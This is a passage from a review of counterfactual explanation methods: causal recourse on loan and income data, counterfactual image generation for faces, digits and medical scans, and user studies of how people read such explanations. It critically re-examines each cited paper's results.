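Fatemi and colleagues compared BRACE, which balances closeness in features against closeness in noise terms, with three earlier methods on the German credit data. They assumed that gender and age affect the loan amount, which affects the repayment period. They fitted linear equations to these relations and used logistic regression as the predictor. One of their two examples is a 24-year-old woman whom the predictor classifies as high-risk. Each method looks for a low-risk counterfactual without changing her gender:

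| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Loan per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $89.75 |
| Closest input (Wachter and colleagues) | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 |
| Minimal interventions (Karimi and colleagues) | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $123.8 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112.2 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76.4 |

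The closest-input search and the minimal interventions agree because the repayment period comes last in the causal graph and so affects no other feature. Someone who shortens it reaches exactly the input that the closest-input search found. The causal model would have mattered if the best single change had been to the loan amount, since a smaller loan would also have shortened the repayment period.

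BRACE lowers the loan amount because the smaller loan accounts for part of the shorter repayment period, so the noise term for the period has to change less. DeepBC considers only the noise terms, so it spreads the change over all three and makes the woman three years older. The result could reasonably describe a similar person who would have been low-risk, but it is poor advice for someone who needs a loan now.

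Fatemi and colleagues consider BRACE's answers more actionable. They argue that the 48-month repayment period suggests what the woman can afford, so an explanation is less useful if it moves her monthly payment far from the actual 89.75 dollars. The payment rises by 46 per cent with the closest input and by 25 per cent with BRACE at λ = 1.2. They don't give the figure for DeepBC, but its loan and repayment period imply a payment 15 per cent lower than the actual one, which makes DeepBC the best of the three by their own criterion.

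The same is true of the other example, a 27-year-old man who wants 14,027 dollars over 60 months. His payment rises by 64 per cent with the closest input, by 50 per cent with BRACE at λ = 1.2, and by only 21 per cent with DeepBC. DeepBC does this by reducing the loan to 11,599 dollars, which may not be enough for what he wants to buy, and by raising his age by almost five years.

When λ rises from 1 to 1.2, the reduction in the woman's loan grows from 221 to 572 dollars. The data don't determine λ, so the bank could justify either reduction.

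Fatemi and colleagues also tested whether BRACE is sensitive to errors in the equations. They added random errors to the equation for the loan amount three times, and got loans of 3,572 to 3,839 dollars and repayment periods of 33.2 to 33.5 months. This test is less demanding than it seems, because BRACE leaves age and gender unchanged. The part of the loan amount that the equation predicts from them is therefore the same before and after, and cancels out of the change in the noise term, so the errors should not affect the comparison between answers that leave age and gender unchanged. Errors in the equation that links the loan amount to the repayment period would have tested the method properly.

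Two people, linear equations and a simple predictor can illustrate how the methods differ, but they can't show which works better in general. Fatemi and colleagues chose a simple predictor so they could compute exact solutions, and left neural networks to future work.

### Changing which noise terms may vary

de Aguas and Jullum used the Adult data to measure how much an explanation depends on its scope, the set of noise terms that may differ from their actual values. Their income predictor uses education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation. They took a causal graph from earlier research and fitted each equation with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

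They selected 200 people with an unfavourable prediction and generated 1,000 alternative sets of noise terms for each. A setting ρ controls how similar the new noise terms are to the old ones, from drawn afresh by the model at ρ = 0 to unchanged at ρ = 1. The table shows the results for ρ = 0. Its last three columns cover only the alternatives with a favourable prediction.

| Noise terms that may vary | Favourable prediction | More education | Longer hours | Different occupation |
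|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 7.6% | 99.6% | 76.6% | 63.3% |
| All four of the predictor's features | 8.2% | 91.6% | 77.2% | 86.5% |
| All in the model | 8.9% | 91.5% | 79.7% | 87.7% |

When only the noise in education may vary, the favourable alternatives almost always include more education. Most also include longer hours and a different occupation, because education affects both in the model. When more is allowed to vary, education becomes slightly less important and a change of occupation much more common. Someone who asks what would have led to a higher predicted income could therefore get different answers from the same model, depending on which circumstances the modeller allows to vary.

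Requiring similar circumstances makes favourable predictions rarer. At ρ = 0.9, between 3.2 and 5.1 per cent of the alternatives led to one. When only the noise in education could vary, the simulation produced no favourable alternative for 57.5 per cent of the people, so averages at this setting leave out the hardest cases.

The figures for occupation also depend on the arbitrary order in which the model lists the occupations. For each person, the model divides the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per occupation, in alphabetical order. The length of each segment is the probability of that occupation given the person's education and other causes. The person's noise term is a point in the segment of their actual occupation. If their education changes, the segments grow or shrink, and the point may fall in a different one. With another order, the same probabilities would change who switches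 occupation and which occupation they switch to. Data on who has which job can't show which order is right.

de Aguas and Jullum checked that the recovered noise terms reproduced all eight variables for 1,500 people outside the training data. This confirms that the calculation works, but any noise terms that the model obtains by reversing its own equations should pass. They describe the graph as a benchmark, not as something the data identify, and draw no conclusions about what actually raises incomes. Their results also don't account for errors in the fitted equations.

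### What known, fitted and assumed equations can prove

Researchers who know a simulation's equations can compute what would have happened to each simulated person, so a single case is enough to prove that closest-input advice can make things worse. It does so in the simulation by Crupi and colleagues, but how often depends on the numbers they chose. If X₂ had a weight of 0.5 in the outcome instead of 3, lowering X₁ would have been right with or without the causal model. Mahajan and colleagues also set the parameters of their small simulation by hand so that staying close to the actual input could conflict with the causal condition. Such simulations don't show how common the problem is among real applicants.

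Fitted equations let researchers compare methods on real records, and new data can show how well each equation predicts a feature from its assumed causes. But an equation can predict well even if its causal arrow points the wrong way or it assumes the wrong kind of noise. Scores for causal compliance also favour methods that use the same equations as the score. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a similar problem for counterfactual explanations in general. There is no clear guidance on what to measure beyond whether the prediction changes, and papers that introduce a method generally show it doing better on selected measures. A harder test would be to generate explanations with one fitted model and score them with another that fits the data equally well but has different causal arrows or a different kind of noise.

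Assumed rules are the easiest to check because the check requires no fitted equations. An explanation that requires someone to become younger, for example, is clearly bad advice. Satisfying the rules is only weak evidence that the advice is good, because a short list of rules leaves out most of what matters to the person. None of these experiments followed real applicants who acted on their explanations and then applied again, which researchers would need to do to find out whether causal explanations give better advice.

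## Experiments on images and text

A causal model of loan applicants can use table columns such as salary and savings directly as variables. A photograph has only pixels, and no single pixel records a person's age or whether they have a beard. Researchers who want a causal model of photographs therefore have to name the attributes that matter, measure them, and train a network to generate an image from them. Each step can introduce errors even if the causal graph is correct.

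### Explaining an image without causes

Kladny and colleagues built a non-causal image method to compare with their own, DeepBC. It follows the pattern of earlier image tools and uses two networks. An autoencoder compresses a face into a short list of numbers, its *code*, and can turn a code back into a face. A predictor takes a face and returns a score, for example for how strongly the face shows a beard. The search then solves

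> minimise distance(new code, old code)
> subject to predictor(face decoded from the new code) = desired score

This is the same closest-input search, but it measures distance between codes instead of pixels. Every candidate has to come from the decoder, so the search can't simply add invisible specks to the original photograph.

The result explains the predictor, since it is a nearby face with a different score. But the method has no variables for age, gender or baldness. Suppose it adds a beard to a woman's face, and the new face also looks male and has less hair. The method can't show whether the change of gender led to the beard and the hair loss, or whether the three changes merely lie in the same direction in the code. It also can't limit the change to one or two attributes, because it doesn't identify which parts of the code belong to which attribute.

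### One network for each equation

The deep structural causal models Pawlowski and colleagues introduced in 2020 add the missing variables. Each attribute has its own equation, as with tabular data, and the image is another variable, caused by the attributes. Kladny and colleagues used such a model for Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose stroke thickness and brightness follow known equations. One normalizing flow, a reversible network, generates the thickness, and another generates the brightness from the thickness. A variational autoencoder generates the image of the digit from its thickness, its brightness and 32 other numbers.

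To find out what a particular digit would have looked like with a thicker stroke, the model goes through the usual three steps:

1. It runs the two flows backwards to recover the noise terms for thickness and brightness, and encodes the image to get the 32 numbers.
2. It sets the thickness to its new value and recomputes the brightness.
3. It decodes the same 32 numbers with the new thickness and brightness.

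The decoder already receives the thickness and brightness, so ideally the 32 numbers hold only what is left, such as which digit it is and the writer's style, but nothing guarantees this. If the 32 numbers still contain some information about thickness, the new image may mix the old stroke with the new one.

The 32 numbers are the image's noise term, and other networks recover something quite different. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, compare them:

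| Network that draws the image | What it recovers as the image's noise |
|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | one code, plus leftover differences |
| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | several codes, plus leftover differences |
| Generative adversarial network | one code |
| Diffusion model | a pattern of noise |
| Diffusion model with an added encoder | a pattern of noise, a code for the overall content, and small corrections for the drawing steps |

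A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. Running the steps in reverse turns a photograph into the pattern that would have produced it.

In the loan example, the noise term stood for something definite, such as the applicant's low rent. But Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out that the noise recovered from a photograph is a property of the chosen network rather than of the picture. Two networks can generate equally convincing faces and still differ in what they keep the same when a person ages. The optimal-transport condition of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues would remove this ambiguity by assumption, but it has to be part of the training and can't be added to a finished network.

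### Brighter digits and thicker strokes

The true equations for the digits are

> thickness := 0.5 + U₁
> brightness := 64 + 191 × S(0.5 × U₂ + 2 × thickness − 5)

where S is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). U₁ averages 2, and U₂ follows a standard bell curve. The noise in the brightness equation is not additive. The same change in U₂ matters a lot for a digit of medium brightness and hardly at all for one that is already near the maximum of 255.

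A digit with a thickness of 2.5 and U₂ = 0 has a brightness of 159.5. An intervention that sets the brightness to 200 leaves the thickness at 2.5, whereas backtracking can reach 200 by raising U₂, U₁ or both. With the true equations and equal weights on standardised noise terms, the nearest solution has a thickness of about 2.9 and a U₂ of about 0.2, so most of the extra brightness comes from a thicker stroke. In the experiments, which used learned equations, DeepBC also made digits thicker when it brightened them, while the intervention changed only their brightness. When Kladny and colleagues put more weight on the noise term for thickness, the two methods gave more similar results.

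They describe the digits produced by the intervention as violating the causal laws. Large changes do produce digits that look nothing like the data. A brightness of 250 at a thickness of 2.5 would need a U₂ of about 7.2, which practically never occurs. But a brightness of 200 needs a U₂ of only 1.8, and about 3.5 per cent of digits with that thickness are at least that bright. Such a digit is unusual but consistent with the equations.

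If the question is about thickness instead, the two methods agree. Both give this digit a brightness of about 204 at a thickness of 3, because thickness has no causes in the model that backtracking could trace the change to.

Kladny and colleagues used this agreement to test the effect of a wrong graph. They retrained the model with the arrow reversed, so that brightness caused thickness, and again computed counterfactuals for a change in thickness. With the correct arrow, the counterfactual brightness had been the same under every distance function they tried, but now it depended on the function because the search could reach the new thickness by changing the noise in brightness. They already knew which arrow was correct and, as in the loan example, could not have inferred it from this instability.

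### A beard for an elderly woman

The causal equations that produce images of faces are unknown. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with a set of yes-or-no labels. Kladny and colleagues used four of these labels: age, gender, beard and baldness. They adopted a causal graph that earlier researchers had assumed, in which age and gender each affect beard and baldness, and all four affect the picture.

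DeepBC needs smooth variables, so the researchers also trained a classifier for each attribute and replaced the labels with its standardised scores. The causal model uses these scores in place of the real attributes and treats them as causes of the picture, even though the classifiers compute them from the picture. The experiment therefore doesn't explain the four classifiers, and if one of them classifies a shadow as a beard, the error carries over into the causal model.

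In the main example, the starting point is a photograph of an elderly woman, and the question is what would have been different had she had a beard. The sparse version of DeepBC, limited to changing two noise terms, makes the person male and leaves the age unchanged. Baldness also increases, although its noise term hasn't changed, because old men are often bald in this model.

The comparison method measures distance in the attributes themselves. It predicts the beard score from the other three attributes and searches for a small change to them that gives the desired score. It also makes the person male, but it leaves baldness unchanged because changing it would add to the distance. The result is an old man with as much hair as the woman had, which is possible but isn't what the causal model predicts for this person.

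Another example starts with a bearded man and removes the beard. DeepBC changes only the noise term for beards, since many men have no beard. The comparison method has no such noise term, so it can change the predicted beard score only by changing another attribute, and it makes the man female. This example seems to show DeepBC's advantage more clearly than the one with the elderly woman's hair. A method that explains a real outcome needs some way to represent whatever the other variables don't determine.

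### What the scores for faces measure

An appendix compares the methods over 500 trials. In each trial, Kladny and colleagues picked one of the four attributes at random and gave it a new random value. The table shows the average change in the attributes, the average change in their noise terms, and how implausible the new combination of attributes was. Lower values are better on all three measures.

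| Method | Attributes (squared) | Noise terms (squared) | Noise terms (absolute) | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the attributes | 1.778 | 2.304 | 1.080 | 0.984 |
| Non-causal search in the image code | 0.852 | 1.286 | 0.887 | 0.153 |
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| DeepBC with a wrong graph | 0.690 | 0.504 | 0.400 | 0.311 |
| DeepBC | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.310 | 0.301 |

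The researchers measure causal compliance with the two columns for noise terms. DeepBC scores best in both, but only by tiny margins, and the runner-up differs. With squared changes, the wrong graph scores 0.504 and DeepBC 0.498, a negligible difference because the standard error of each average is about 0.04. With absolute changes, the wrong graph does clearly worse, but the intervention nearly ties with DeepBC. The near-tie between the two graphs on squared changes is less surprising after the loan example, where reversing the arrow made no difference. In that example the equations were linear and the noise was Gaussian, conditions that the face model meets only roughly.

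DeepBC's lead over the non-causal search is much larger, but the comparison is uneven. The non-causal search returns only an image, so the researchers had to use classifiers to identify its attributes, and any flaw in the image or the classifier could count as a change. For DeepBC, they took the attributes directly from the equations without checking that the image showed them. The starting faces also came from DeepBC's own model. The non-causal search did best of all the methods on the plausibility measure, so its faces had believable combinations of attributes even without a causal graph.

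### Delivering the change and keeping the person

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to draw better counterfactual images. Researchers judge the images by measures such as these:

- *Effectiveness* is whether a separate classifier finds the requested attribute in the new image. For yes-or-no attributes the usual score is F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 at best.
- *Composition* is how much the image drifts when the model recovers its noise and redraws it with nothing changed.
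- *Identity preservation* is how similar the new image looks to the old one. The usual score is LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network that tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. Lower is better.
- *Realism* compares a whole set of generated images with real ones. The usual score is FID, and again lower is better.

In these tests the classifiers only mark the results. Nobody is trying to explain them.

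Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, wanted diffusion models to keep more of the original person. The recovered noise pattern mainly stores fine structure, so they added an encoder whose code stays fixed while the model draws and holds features such as the shape of the face. A further setting, the guidance scale, amplifies the requested change. They put glasses on celebrities or removed them, and got these results:

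| Recovered noise | Guidance | Glasses correct (F1) | Visual distance | Drift with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | none | 0.941 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Pattern only | 3 | 0.993 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| Pattern and code | none | 0.933 | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| Pattern and code | 3 | 0.977 | 0.107 | 0.174 |

The code keeps the face more recognisable but slightly reduces effectiveness. Stronger guidance increases effectiveness but makes the face less recognisable. A good preservation score therefore means little unless the requested change also happened. When Rasal and colleagues used an older diffusion method to turn one handwritten digit into another, it succeeded in only 17 per cent of cases, and it preserved the images well largely because it hardly changed them.

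Their early experiments with smiles also show that the network that draws the picture can learn spurious correlations even when the graph among the attributes is correct. Changing a person's smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses, although the graph contained no such effects. The researchers reduced this by giving the network four more attributes, including baldness and hats, so that it no longer had to infer them from the smile.

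The method generates images and does not explain a predictor, but one of its tests suggests how it could help explain one. Some mammograms contain small triangular or circular skin markers, which classifiers can wrongly learn to associate with cancer. Rasal and colleagues used 22,012 labelled mammograms to train a model that removed about 95 per cent of the triangles and 92 per cent of the circles in their test set, while keeping breast density and cancer status fixed. These percentages measure only whether the markers are gone, but an auditor could run a cancer classifier on the images before and after removal to see whether it relies on the markers.

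### A frozen image generator with a causal model attached

Training a new diffusion model for every set of attributes takes a lot of computation. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) instead attaches a small network to Stable Diffusion, an existing text-to-image model, without changing that model's weights. It converts each attribute into a form that Stable Diffusion processes like a word in the prompt. During training, a penalty keeps the representations of different attributes apart, so that changing one attribute is less likely to affect another.

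The images are high-dimensional, but the equations among the attributes have additive noise. The restriction that once limited causal explanations to simple tables therefore still applies to the attributes, although the design allows other equations.

On CelebA, the adapter produced far more realistic faces than three earlier deep causal models, with an FID of 8.2 against 27.9 for the best of them. Its effectiveness scores for gender (0.999) and beards (0.521) were the highest in the comparison, but a hierarchical autoencoder scored higher on age (0.654 against 0.585) and baldness (0.611 against 0.588).

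In one example, the researchers give a woman a beard. A simpler version of the adapter also gives her male facial features, while the full version adds only the beard. DeepBC turned the elderly woman in its example into a man. The full adapter and DeepBC both give correct results, but for different questions. An intervention on the beard doesn't change its causes, whereas backtracking searches for circumstances in which a beard would ordinarily have grown.

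A simulated pendulum provides a better test of the causal part, because physics determines the right answer. The angle of the pendulum and the position of a lamp determine the length and position of the pendulum's shadow. When the researchers moved the lamp, the error in the shadow's length was 0.235 without a causal graph, 0.104 with a graph that contained a wrong arrow, and 0.051 with the correct graph. For the shadow's position, the wrong graph did as well as the correct one. So a wrong arrow can make one answer much less accurate without affecting another, and even a partly wrong graph was better here than no graph. That may not hold for faces or loans, where a graph could be wrong in more ways than in this simple physical system.

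*Causal-Adapter*, too, generates counterfactual images without explaining a predictor.

### How exactly must a model recover the noise?

A diffusion model reverses its steps only approximately, so turning a photograph into noise and back loses some information. In *The Causal Round Trip*, Wu, Wang and Li (2025) argue that this loss limits the accuracy of every counterfactual, however much data one has. They replace the usual procedure with one whose backward steps exactly undo its forward steps. They tested it on simulations and tabular data, leaving images to future work. They estimate treatment effects rather than explain a predictor.

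In one comparison, the average error in the effects on individuals was 1,072 with the exact procedure, 2,086 with the approximate one, and about 442,000 with a normalizing flow, even though the flow is also exactly reversible. Wu and colleagues take this to show that a model can fit the data and still learn the wrong causal mechanism. That is possible, but it is hard to explain such a large error this way, because a flow that only matched the wrong noise terms to people should still predict outcomes in the ordinary range.

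Their own score for the recovered noise is more troubling. It is

> exp(−(a + b))

where a is the squared error in the recovered noise, divided by the average square of the true noise, and b is the loss from inexact reversal. For their method they set b to 0, and the score is 0.3679 in all five runs. This number is e⁻¹, so a is 1. By this measure, the recovered noise is as far from the truth as if the method had returned 0 for everybody.

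Exact reversal also mattered less to the method's accuracy than an extra training goal that rewards predicting the outcome. In a simulation where the true average effect was about 202, the full method had an error of 12. The error rose to 18 without exact reversal and to 65 without the extra training goal.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues asked whether an image model has to recover the noise. They tested a method that starts from the original picture. At each step, it runs the network once with the old attributes and once with the new ones, then changes the picture by the difference between the two outputs. If the attributes are the same, the difference is zero and the picture doesn't change. A causal model still computes the new attributes, with their noise terms, but the method doesn't recover the noise in the image.

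Using the same pretrained image generator, they compared this direct method with the round trip through noise:

| Attribute changed | Effectiveness, round trip | Effectiveness, direct | Visual distance, round trip | Visual distance, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

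For age and gender, the direct method makes the change about as well and keeps the picture much closer to the original. For baldness it hardly changes anything, which Vishnubhatla and colleagues attribute to the rarity of bald people in the generator's training data. With a smaller network that they trained on CelebA themselves, the direct method was more effective for all four attributes when given equal compute. But that network often produced much the same face regardless of who was in the original photograph. Neither measure reveals this problem, because the face has the requested attribute and is no further from the original than expected for a genuine counterfactual of that person.

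The same conflict appeared in brain scans. The researchers requested larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, in 273 images. The round trip produced 82 per cent of the requested enlargement and the direct method 47 per cent. When the researchers requested the original size again, the round trip ended at a distance of 0.43 from the original scan and the direct method at 0.05. The round trip also produced 15 unstable images, while the direct method produced none. A doctor who wants to see how a disease might progress needs both the full enlargement and the rest of the scan to still match the patient.

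These scores are hard to compare between papers. Vishnubhatla and colleagues measured an effectiveness of 0.122 for baldness with the hierarchical autoencoder, whereas *Causal-Adapter* reports 0.611. For the adapter, they measured 0.497, compared with the reported 0.588. Different classifiers or ways of scoring could explain much of the difference. Vishnubhatla and colleagues also prove that if two methods both produce the requested attributes exactly, no score computed from those attributes can distinguish them, even if one generates an image of a different person. Their method also generates only images.

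### Using the images to explain a classifier

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) connects a causal model of attributes to the classifier being explained. The causal model describes how *concepts* such as age, grey hair and glasses affect one another. A generator produces an image from the concepts and everything else about the photograph, such as the background, and the classifier takes this image as input. The framework uses separate variables for the real attribute "young" (Y) and the classifier's output "young" (Ŷ).

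An explanation states how likely a change in a concept would have been to change the classifier's output for this photograph. Bjøru and colleagues call this the *probability of sufficiency* and compute it as

> the sum, over all values that the affected concepts could take, of
> P(this person would have those values after the change)
> × (1 if the classifier gives the new output for the resulting picture, otherwise 0)

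Suppose we change a man from young to old, and the causal model gives him a 70 per cent chance of grey hair. If the classifier labels the picture with grey hair "old" and the one without it "young", the probability of sufficiency is 0.7. The calculation includes both the effect of age on hair and the effect of the resulting picture on the classifier's output. If we change only the hair, age stays the same, because hair colour does not cause age.

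They tried this on CelebA with two classifiers, one for whether a person is young and one for whether they are attractive, both more than 80 per cent accurate. In one example, the classifier labels a man and a woman as young. Adding glasses changes neither label, but grey hair alone changes the man's label to old, while the woman's stays the same. A layperson can understand this description of the classifier's behaviour, which would be hard to obtain from pixels.

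How much one can trust it depends on the other two parts. Bjøru and colleagues chose concepts that correlated strongly with the classifier's predictions, so their explanations could not include the background even if the classifier relied on it. They used a large language model to help decide the direction of the causal arrows, and chose noise distributions that were simple, meaningful and compatible with the data. They acknowledge that no amount of data would reveal the true equations, and propose reporting a range of probabilities when several causal models remain possible.

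The generator can also introduce errors. If it makes the man's skin slightly rougher when it turns his hair grey, the classifier may be reacting to the skin. Kelly and colleagues kept generative models out of their medical method for this reason. Bjøru and colleagues also simplify by using the entire original photograph to represent "everything else". Their theory requires this part to be independent of the concepts, but the photograph still shows the old hair colour. One could at least measure these errors from the generator by having it redraw each photograph with no concept changed and counting how often the classifier changes its answer.

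### From pictures to letters

The same framework can describe text, with words in place of pixels. Kladny and colleagues note that researchers have already used deep structural causal models for language. A test on text could also avoid the main weakness of the tests on real faces, because its designers could write the equations first and generate the documents from them.

Suppose a bank has a language model read applicants' letters and recommend who should get a loan. The designers could draw salaries and savings from the equations of the loan example, write a letter for each applicant, and record all the noise terms. They would then write a second letter for the applicant who earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000, this time with a salary of 85,000. This letter has to give the savings as 28,000, the value that follows from the equations. The language model's recommendation for the second letter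 is a reference answer for scoring any explanation of the form "had the salary been 85,000, the recommendation would have been different". A letter that kept the savings at 25,000 would correspond to the clerk's typing error.

Holding everything else fixed is again the hard part. Two letters can state the same facts but differ in tone, length or order, and any of these differences might affect the language model's recommendation. A fixed template would keep the wording constant, but the letters would not resemble what people write. The designers could instead produce many letters for each set of facts and compare the average recommendations. Averaging would remove most of the accidental effects of wording, but the result would be about applicants with those facts rather than this applicant's letter.

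## Studies with people: what users infer and how far they trust it

A loan applicant usually receives a counterfactual explanation as a sentence, and what they do next depends on how they interpret it. Developers of these methods seldom check how users interpret the explanations. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21 per cent of the papers included any test with users, and about 7 per cent tested a specific property of the proposed method.

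### From a prediction to a belief about causes

A closest-input explanation describes the predictor. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that predictors learn correlations from their training data, which may not match causes in the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested whether readers distinguish these correlations from causes.

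In their first experiment, 93 people from the UK and Ireland gave advice to a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. They considered nine factors. An advanced degree and the choice between private and public sector plausibly affect a salary. An office plant and a smart watch don't. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips. The researchers divided the participants at random:

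- 30 people heard nothing about AI.
- 31 people learned that an AI system uses these factors and predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000.
- 32 people also received a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had rented a penthouse, the system would have predicted at least £30,000.

For each factor, all participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The last rating was the measure of causal belief.

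People who received counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. The increase appeared for most factors, but not reliably for the degree and the sector, which people already recommended strongly. Expectations, by contrast, were higher in both AI groups than in the group without AI, and the counterfactuals made no significant further difference. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, not how well they thought the factors predicted one.

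They call the effect relatively small, with an η² of 0.03, so the groups account for about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The evidence is also weaker than the published significance tests suggest. Their test result gives 0.03 under the usual formula only if all 837 ratings count as separate observations. But 93 people gave nine ratings each, and ratings from the same person tend to resemble one another.

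People who saw only the prediction did not know how much each factor mattered, whereas the counterfactuals implied that each factor alone could change the result. No group received an explanation in any other form, so the experiment can't show whether the effect came from the "if" wording or would have followed from any explanation.

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and gave half of each group a warning. Those shown counterfactuals were warned that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors need not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations concern those correlations too. Without the warning, counterfactuals again led to the strongest recommendations. Tešić and Hahn found that the warning reduced these recommendations to the level of the groups who saw only the prediction.

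However, the correction was incomplete, because people who had read the warning still recommended the changes more strongly than people who had heard nothing about AI. In this experiment, just learning that an AI system used the factors was enough to raise recommendations, even with the warning. Participants also saw the warning again just before they answered, so a line in a bank's small print might have less effect.

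### Predicting the system and feeling satisfied with it

An explanation can affect people's satisfaction and trust differently from their understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an earlier study in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of the system. In another study it describes, by Wang and Yin, counterfactual explanations improved comprehension but did not reliably increase trust.

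Several experiments compare counterfactual explanations with "causal" ones. Psychologists call any sentence with "because" causal, so the "causal" explanations in these experiments involve no causal model of the features.

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simulated app, SafeLimit, which judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time, and whether their stomach is full. Participants first judged 40 cases and, after each, saw the right answer with one of three kinds of sentence. Counterfactual sentences were like "if John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit". Causal sentences were like "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and control sentences only stated the result. Participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

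| | Counterfactual | "Because" | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, out of 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, out of 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved participants' predictions compared with no explanation, but not significantly compared with explanations using "because". The paper reports the improvement over no explanation as 0.22 standard deviations, although its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.57. Participants could have been right half the time by guessing, so they did not understand the app very well.

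The only reliable difference in satisfaction and trust was that counterfactuals were rated higher than "because" explanations. Counterfactuals did not raise trust significantly above a bare statement of the result, so this study gives little evidence that they create unearned trust. One possible reason for the lower ratings is that a "because" explanation repeats a number already on the screen, while a counterfactual adds a second number that would change the decision.

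Practice helped people with gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not with weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. It may therefore not help with loans, where salary and savings are both continuous. *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023) and an extended journal version (2024) develop this point.

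In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) matched the counterfactual and causal explanations more closely by leaving out the numbers, so that they compared "if she had drunk more units" with "because she drank few units". They also added an unfamiliar app, ChemSafe, which classifies chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. It follows the same logic as SafeLimit but uses technical terms in place of weight and alcohol. Participants rated the explanations of 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases.

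In the first experiment, 177 people predicted what the app would decide. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful, and the wording accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings that familiarity left unexplained. But they predicted the app's decisions equally well with either wording. Familiarity had more effect on their predictions, which were correct 66 per cent of the time for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals.

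In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. This time counterfactuals did help, by a small margin, to bring people's decisions into line with the app's. The advantage depended on the outcome:

- When the app's verdict was good, such as "under the limit", people decided better after counterfactual explanations.
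- When the verdict was bad, they decided better after "because".

Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation helps most when it mentions the bad outcome, either as a fact or as something that could have happened. When a loan is refused, the refusal is the bad outcome, but a counterfactual explanation mentions only the approval. If the result carries over to banking, counterfactual explanations help less than "because" explanations in the setting where they are usually used.

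These studies can't show whether people mistake how a model behaves for how the world works, because the two closely match in these studies. SafeLimit uses an established formula for blood alcohol, and drinking less does lower blood alcohol.

### When the system is wrong

Celar and Byrne then reversed every decision and explanation. The alcohol app now implied, for example, that someone would have been over the limit if they had drunk less. In two further experiments, 184 people predicted the app's decisions and 186 made their own.

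People who used the alcohol app saw that something was wrong. They rated its explanations as unhelpful and agreed with it in only 42 to 43 per cent of new cases. People who used the chemical app agreed with it in 52 to 53 per cent and rated its explanations as more helpful. They lacked the knowledge to notice the reversal. Counterfactual and "because" explanations did equally well, so neither wording protected people from a faulty system.

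Explanations can also make people feel that they understand a system when they do not. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who received rules as explanations reported a better understanding than people who received no explanation, but they were no better at predicting what the app would do. They also tended to follow its advice when it was wrong.

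### Which past do people imagine?

Readers also have to decide what else would have been different. Psychologists have studied when people choose the interventional reading and when they choose the backtracking one, mostly with abstract machines that work like the firing squad. For example, component A switches on B and C, and either of those is enough to switch on D. All four are on, and participants judge whether D would have operated if B had not.

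As in the firing squad example, the answer is yes if A stays on (the interventional reading) and no if A would have been off too (the backtracking reading).

Early results conflicted. *Two causal theories of counterfactual conditionals* (Rips, 2010) tested two formal theories and found that neither correctly predicted people's backtracking. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) contrasts two other studies. About 80 per cent of people in Sloman and Lagnado's study said that event D would still have occurred, while almost everyone in Rips and Edwards's study said that it would not. Sloman and Lagnado always asked about D before event A, whereas Rips and Edwards let people choose the order, and most began with A.

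Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore varied the order for 320 people. They used machines that were all on or all off, and in which D needed either B or C, or both:

| First question | Fully backtracking answers | Fully interventional answers | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the cause, A | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| About the effect, D | 15 | 68 | 77 |

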